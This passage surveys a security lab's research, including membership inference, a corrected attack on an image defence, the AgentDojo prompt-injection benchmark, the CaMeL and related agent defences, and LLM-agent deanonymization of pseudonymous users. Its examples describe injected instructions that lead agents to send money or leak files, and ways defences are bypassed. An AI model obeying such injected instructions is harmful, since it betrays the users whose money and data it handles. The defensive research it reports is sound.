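The comparison used only one dataset, and a stronger attack on DP-SGD may exist. When the team raised DP-SGD's accuracy to about 92%, exposure rose to 63.2%, so DP-SGD has no clear advantage over SELENA or data-free distillation at that level. Very high accuracy may require a model to memorize its most unusual examples.

### Proving what a model was trained on

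Those experiments worked because the researchers trained the models themselves and knew what was in the data, whereas a newspaper suing an AI company doesn't know what the company's model was trained on. Several researchers had suggested using membership inference as evidence in such cases, but Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that it can't provide that evidence.

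A convincing test must rarely accuse an innocent company. To measure how often it does, the newspaper would need to know how the model would behave if it had been trained without the newspaper's articles. That would require retraining the whole model, which is far too expensive, and outsiders don't know the rest of the training data anyway.

The shortcuts fail as well. One compares the disputed articles with articles published after the model was finished, but newer articles mention newer events, so the model may react to the dates. Another compares an article with its unpublished drafts, but other people quote and discuss a published article, and the model may have learned from those quotations and discussions.

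Zhang and colleagues offered three methods that do work. In the first, the newspaper adds a random nine-digit code to each article before publishing it. Later, it ranks all billion possible codes by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model wasn't trained on the article, the real code has at most a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the top 1,000. The newspaper can calculate this without retraining a model. The other two methods are to put a statistical watermark in the text, or to get the model to reproduce a long passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

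Codes and watermarks must be added before publication, so they don't help with articles that companies have already collected. For those, the owner must get the model to reproduce the text, but a model can learn from an article without being able to reproduce it.

### The bug in the group's own attack

In 2024 a new defence against adversarial examples attracted some cautious enthusiasm. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combined predictions from several of its layers. They reported that attacks on the model changed images in ways that made sense to people. For example, an attack meant to make the model predict "cat" produced something cat-like, which suggested that the model had learned what cats look like.

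The lab attacked the defence, as Tramèr had attacked thirteen others in 2020, and reported that it was much weaker than claimed. The attack was supposed to change each colour value in an image by at most 8 steps out of 255. On 22 January 2025, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack's code had exceeded this limit by up to 20 times. Fort wrote that the defence kept "non-trivial robustness" when the limit was enforced.

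Fort was right about the bug. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so ten stages could add up to a change of 80 steps. The group's correction, in Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, gives the excess as 10 times, while Fort gives it as 20 times. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the excess grew with the number of stages.

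The revised paper opens with an acknowledgement of the error and thanks to Fort for finding it. Three researchers from Tübingen and EPFL, who had tested the defence separately, also joined the paper. Under the correct limit, the best attacks reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Each figure is based on 100 test images.

The main criticism therefore still held. The defence had looked strong because the way it combined predictions gave attackers no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced that step with a plain average, built their attacks on the simpler model and used them on the original. Fort's remark about non-trivial robustness also holds in a modest sense, since 11% and 14% are above zero.

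The group also changed its own practice. Its new attack saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original defence. Fort and Tramèr co-wrote a paper in 2026.

### Why language models made the problems harder

Fort could prove that the attack had broken the rules because they set a numerical limit of 8 steps out of 255. Attacks on language models have no equivalent limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (February 2025) argued in *Position* that this is one reason why a field that had struggled with simple problems for a decade was now doing worse. The version published at ICML in 2026 is titled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

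They divide the difficulty into defining, solving and evaluating problems. An image classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but a jailbreak succeeds when the answer is "harmful", which has no formal definition. Even people struggle to judge whether a model's bomb instructions would work. Attackers can also write any text they like, and in some studies they can retrain the model.

Finding the worst attack is also harder for text than for images. A program can search for attacks on an image by following the gradient, because pixels can change by tiny amounts, but words can't. People therefore still find the strongest attacks by hand, and a defender who runs only automated attacks may miss them.

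Evaluation is less reliable because researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and that model makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. Companies also update their models without notice, so one team may be unable to repeat another's experiment. Older research topics, such as unlearning, have similar problems. Unlearning once meant removing the influence of a particular training record, for which exact methods exist. Now it can mean removing all knowledge of bioweapons from a model while keeping its knowledge of biology, and nobody can say exactly where the boundary between the two is.

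Rando and colleagues take several objections seriously. One is that researchers have merely moved from toy problems to real ones, which were bound to be messier. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. They grant that this may be true on average, but reply that most models still give harmful answers under a determined attack, and that rare successes matter more as models become more capable.

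Another objection is that layers of filters may make failures rare enough. The reply, which echoes the Stable Diffusion study, is that companies increasingly rely on complicated safeguards that they keep partly secret. These protect users but also stop outsiders from testing how well they work.

The recommendation is to separate two kinds of research. A paper that exposes a dangerous flaw in a real product can be useful even if it doesn't define "harm" precisely, but one that aims at scientific understanding should choose a problem narrow enough to measure. Prompt injection is a promising candidate in one respect, because a tester can check whether the agent sent the email the attacker asked for.

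## Work on AI agents from 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 the lab and Invariant Labs, the ETH spin-off that Tramèr helped lead, released *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which a program checks what an AI agent has actually done. *AgentDojo* simulates four workplaces with invented data: a Slack workspace, a travel agency, an online bank, and an office with email, calendar and cloud storage. Agents are given 74 tools, such as functions for searching an inbox or making a payment.

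In one of the 97 user tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. The attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account, and hides an instruction to do so in something the agent will read during the task. The team paired every user task with every attacker's goal in the same workplace, which gave 629 test cases.

AgentDojo scores usefulness and security separately, because an agent can pay a bill as asked and also send the user's money to an attacker, or avoid an attack only by doing nothing. One check tests whether the agent did the user's task, and another tests whether the attacker got what they wanted. Both are ordinary code that inspects the state of the bank account or inbox afterwards, so an injection can't affect their verdict as it might if a language model were the judge.

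The team tested ten models with a crude attack, a message telling the agent that it had to do the attacker's task first. The paper's success rates are inconsistent. The rate against the best agents is below 25% in the introduction, but in the detailed results for GPT-4o, the model the team studied most closely, it is 45.8% for the basic message and 47.7% for one that used the correct names of the user and the model. The lower figure may describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the team added later and found had a better balance of usefulness and security.

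The attack's success also depended heavily on the setting and the attacker's goal. In the Slack workspace, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read, the attack worked 92% of the time. It never worked when the goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal details, because GPT-4o often did only one of the two. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

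In the most effective defence, the model chose the tools it would need before reading anything untrusted and lost access to the rest, so an agent asked to summarise emails couldn't send any. This reduced the attack's success rate to 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools the user's task required were also enough to carry out the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that such cases might need a planner that hands untrusted material to isolated agents.

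AgentDojo won one of three $50,000 first prizes in SafeBench, a competition for safety benchmarks that drew nearly 100 entries, according to the Center for AI Safety, which ran it. Schmidt Sciences, which also funds the lab, paid for the prizes. Another first prize went to Cybench, a test of hacking skills whose many authors include Pura Peetathawatchai, now one of Tramèr's doctoral students.

### How newer models score

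AgentDojo has grown since its release. *SecOPD* (2026) used a version with 949 test cases, and the added cases are all set in the office workplace.

The original attack is now much less effective against strong models. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), it failed against two current models in every banking case, even without a defence, though the test had only 20 cases per condition. When a separate gateway checked the models' actions, however, it blocked seven that the attacker wanted, including two password changes, so a model with an attack success rate of zero may still attempt some of what an attacker wants.

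*AutoDojo* (2026) found that the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Adding an injection detector reduced this to zero but also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Newly generated attacks then got past the detector in 8.2% of cases, a higher rate than the old attack had achieved without the detector.

The benchmark still separates models in a mixed group. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it and found substantial differences in behaviour. The original attack shows little difference among the strongest models, so testers need new attacks to compare them. These studies used different models, versions and workplaces, so their results can't be combined into a ranking.

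Strong models are still not safe from prompt injection. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models obeyed the attacker, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At those rates, an attacker needs about 12 to 200 attempts on average, and sending that many emails costs little. Researchers have also built harder benchmarks. AgentDyn, described in *StepGuard* (2026), has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't do well just by ignoring every instruction it finds.

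### CaMeL

In March 2025, Debenedetti, Tramèr and a team of Google researchers introduced CaMeL in the paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They assumed that attackers can fool a language model and tried to build a system that stays secure anyway. CaMeL has two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

Suppose a user types, "Find my accountant's address in my inbox and send her my March payslip." An attacker has already emailed the user, claiming that the accountant has a new address and adding an instruction to forward all bank statements.

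The planning model sees only the user's request. It never reads the inbox. It writes a short program, which might look like this:

```
messages = search_inbox("accountant")
address  = reader("What is the accountant's address?", messages)
payslip  = get_file("March payslip")
send_email(to=address, attachment=payslip)
```

The interpreter runs the program. At the second line it passes the emails to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return text. The instruction to forward the bank statements may well fool this model, but nothing happens, because no line of the program forwards bank statements and the reading model can't add one.

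The false address is more dangerous, because the program does need an address. If the reading model returns the attacker's, the last line would send the payslip to the wrong person. The interpreter therefore records where each piece of data came from, and checks this against a security policy before sending anything. A sensible policy would let a private file go to an address that the user typed, but not to one taken from a stranger's email. Under that policy, the interpreter would stop and prompt the user before sending the payslip to the attacker's address.

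In the first version of the paper, CaMeL solved 67% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in force. In a later revision, the figure was 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The paper appeared at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, in April 2026, according to Tramèr's CV.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, June 2025), which shares three authors with CaMeL, describes the limits of this kind of system. A fixed program stops an attacker from adding actions, but the attacker can still influence what goes into them. If a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry can rewrite the text of that email or even hide private data in it using invisible characters. Asking the user for approval helps only if the user pays attention, and tired people approve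 unsafe actions. CaMeL's policies reduce these problems, but somebody has to write them, and stricter policies interrupt the user more often.

### Six ways to limit an agent

People from ETH, Invariant, IBM, Google, Swisscom and other organisations wrote the design patterns paper together, with Tramèr as the contact. They thought general-purpose agents were unlikely to be reliably secure with the current kind of language model, and asked which useful agents people could build safely in the meantime. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

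| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, but the agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get their own document misjudged |
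| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted text only as sealed variables, which a model without tools fills in | Tamper with the text inside a variable |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence which action the agent takes first |

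The map-reduce pattern makes an agent safer but less flexible. For example, an agent might have to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, a single malicious file could contain instructions to send everything to the attacker. If a separate model reads each file and can answer only "invoice" or "not an invoice", the most an attacker can do is get a malicious file classified as an invoice, which they could also do by planting a real one. But the agent can then no longer handle a request like "tell me if anything in these files looks odd", because the answer needs more than a yes or no.

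Designs like these became more attractive in October 2025, when Tramèr and researchers elsewhere reported that many published defences fail against attackers who adapt to them.

### Hiding parts of a web page

CaMeL's planner can write a program that calls a function such as "send_email" without seeing any untrusted data, because tools come with descriptions. Websites are harder because an agent has to look at the page to find the buttons, and the page mixes the site's own menus with comments from strangers.

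The web agent defence by Nikolić and colleagues, which NeurIPS accepted for 2026, solves this by hiding the strangers' parts. The agent sees a placeholder such as "user comment" instead of the comment. If it needs information from the comment, it sends a question to a separate model, which reads the hidden text and may return only a number, a date, true or false, or a choice from a fixed list. A comment saying "Session expired, log in again at this address" can't reach the agent, because a web address isn't an allowed type of answer.

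The team built ten websites with ten tasks each and tested three agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the usual cost. About 15% of the tasks cost less, probably because the agent had less clutter to look through. In a separate test with strengthened attacks, none succeeded.

The restriction caused more trouble on GitLab, a real site where programmers share code, because questions such as "What new feature is this issue requesting?" can't be answered with a date or number. The team therefore let the hidden model return free text if the user approved it first. The agents then did as well as undefended ones, but the security of those tasks depends on the user noticing a bad answer.

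An attacker can also cause a false answer that fits the permitted format. If the agent is looking for a critical bug to work on, a malicious bug report can get the hidden model to answer "true" when asked whether the bug is critical, and the agent will work on the wrong bug. Nikolić and colleagues found examples of this on GitLab and suggest treating several positive answers as a sign of tampering.

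The guarantee also requires the site's owner to be honest and to label every untrusted part correctly. The team labelled three sites by hand, which took only 15 to 30 rules per site. When a language model wrote the labels instead, it missed no kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. An attacker can reach the agent through any element the model misses, so automatic labels are useful but don't give a guarantee. It is unclear how many site owners will label their sites, since they gain little from it unless many of their visitors are agents.

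### From leaking models to searching models

The lab's privacy research changed over the same period. In earlier work, the lab tested privacy defences by examining what a model revealed about its training data. In a February 2026 study, it examined how an attacker could use a model against anyone who writes online under a pseudonym.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can identify the person behind an account from its posts. To avoid exposing pseudonymous users, the team, which included Paleka, Aerni and Tramèr, chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had openly linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a description of each person. The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to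 guess for most of the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right.

The researchers also tried the agent on real interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published anonymously with some details removed. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent apparently identified nine and got two wrong. The researchers had to judge these matches themselves and say they can't be sure of them.

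A larger experiment matched accounts to profiles in a fixed collection. With the threshold set so that 99% of matches were correct, the language model method found 45.1% of the true matches between Hacker News and LinkedIn, while an older method without language models found 0.1%. Linking the same person's accounts in different film communities on Reddit was much harder, and the language model method found 2.8% of the true matches at the same threshold.

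These success rates are probably higher than the agent would achieve on ordinary pseudonymous accounts, because people who link their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide and leave more clues. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a careful attacker wouldn't make more wrong guesses about other people. Even if they are right, the agent would identify fewer people correctly, so a larger share of its answers would be wrong. If it had found only 25 of the 338 people and still named 25 wrongly, half of its answers would have been wrong. Someone who acts on such a list could harass the wrong person.

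The agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile, which matters more than the exact rate. A skilled investigator could always have identified people by hand, but it took hours, so most people weren't worth the trouble. Lermen and colleagues conclude that people can no longer rely on being too obscure to bother with, and that websites should reconsider their policies on pseudonyms. There is no easy fix, because the posts that reveal who people are also make the forums worth reading. To limit misuse, the team did not publish the agent or its exact instructions.

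### Did the lab really shift to agents?

The lab's best-known projects suggest that it moved from privacy and model testing to agents, but a count of the papers on Tramèr's January 2026 CV only weakly supports this.

The count includes all 21 papers with a current group member as first or joint first author. Each paper goes under the year it first appeared online and under one subject, judged mainly by its title. "Attacks and safeguards" covers adversarial examples, jailbreaks, poisoning and filters. "Evaluation" covers consistency checks, forecasting and mathematics.

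| First online | AI agents | Privacy | Attacks and safeguards | Evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 2025 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Only two of the 21 papers, AgentDojo and CaMeL, are about agents. Attacks on models remained the largest subject in 2025. None of the 2025 papers is about privacy, but the identification study from February 2026 is, and with so few papers a single one can change the apparent trend.

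The count also depends on its rule, which leaves out the design patterns paper, because it lists its authors alphabetically, and papers led by people who are no longer in the group or never were. One of those, led by Fredrik Nestaas, is about manipulating language models that work as search engines, which is close to prompt injection. The web agent paper is also missing, because the CV has no preprints from 2026. With a broader rule, the count would include more work on agents, but not enough to make it the lab's main subject. The change is clearer within the work on agents, where the lab published a way to measure attacks in 2024 and mostly defences after that.

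The lab also studied questions unrelated to attackers, such as how useful language models would be to working mathematicians. For *RealMath*, Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) had a model search more than 9,000 research papers for theorems with a single exact answer, such as a formula for the number of triangles in a certain kind of graph, and turned them into 633 questions. OpenAI's o3, the best of the models they tried on these questions, answered 49.1% correctly. It answered 27.9% of the hardest questions across the benchmark correctly.

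Those models are long out of date, but the method can produce over 70 new questions a month from papers too recent for newer models to have seen in training. The questions test only whether a model can find the answer, not whether it can prove it, which is the hard part in much of mathematics.

### A conference on real attacks

In 2026 Tramèr also helped to launch an annual conference on the security of AI systems in use. Stanford Security Lab's *The Real World AI Security conference 2026* (2026) describes it as a meeting of academic researchers and people from industry, focused on attacks and defences that matter in practice. The first conference took place at Stanford from 23 to 25 June, and Dan Boneh, Tramèr's former doctoral supervisor, gave the opening remarks.

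Prompt injection was the subject of the first session and came up on all three days. Two talks covered injections that researchers had found on real websites. Two speakers from Google described defences for Google Workspace, and two from OpenAI spoke about real-world attacks involving AI agents. From the lab, the programme lists Shafran as chair of the session on securing agents, and Debenedetti as chair of the session on benchmarks and speaker on testing and defending against prompt injection (Stanford Security Lab, 2026). Tramèr gave a keynote called "The Security Turing Test".
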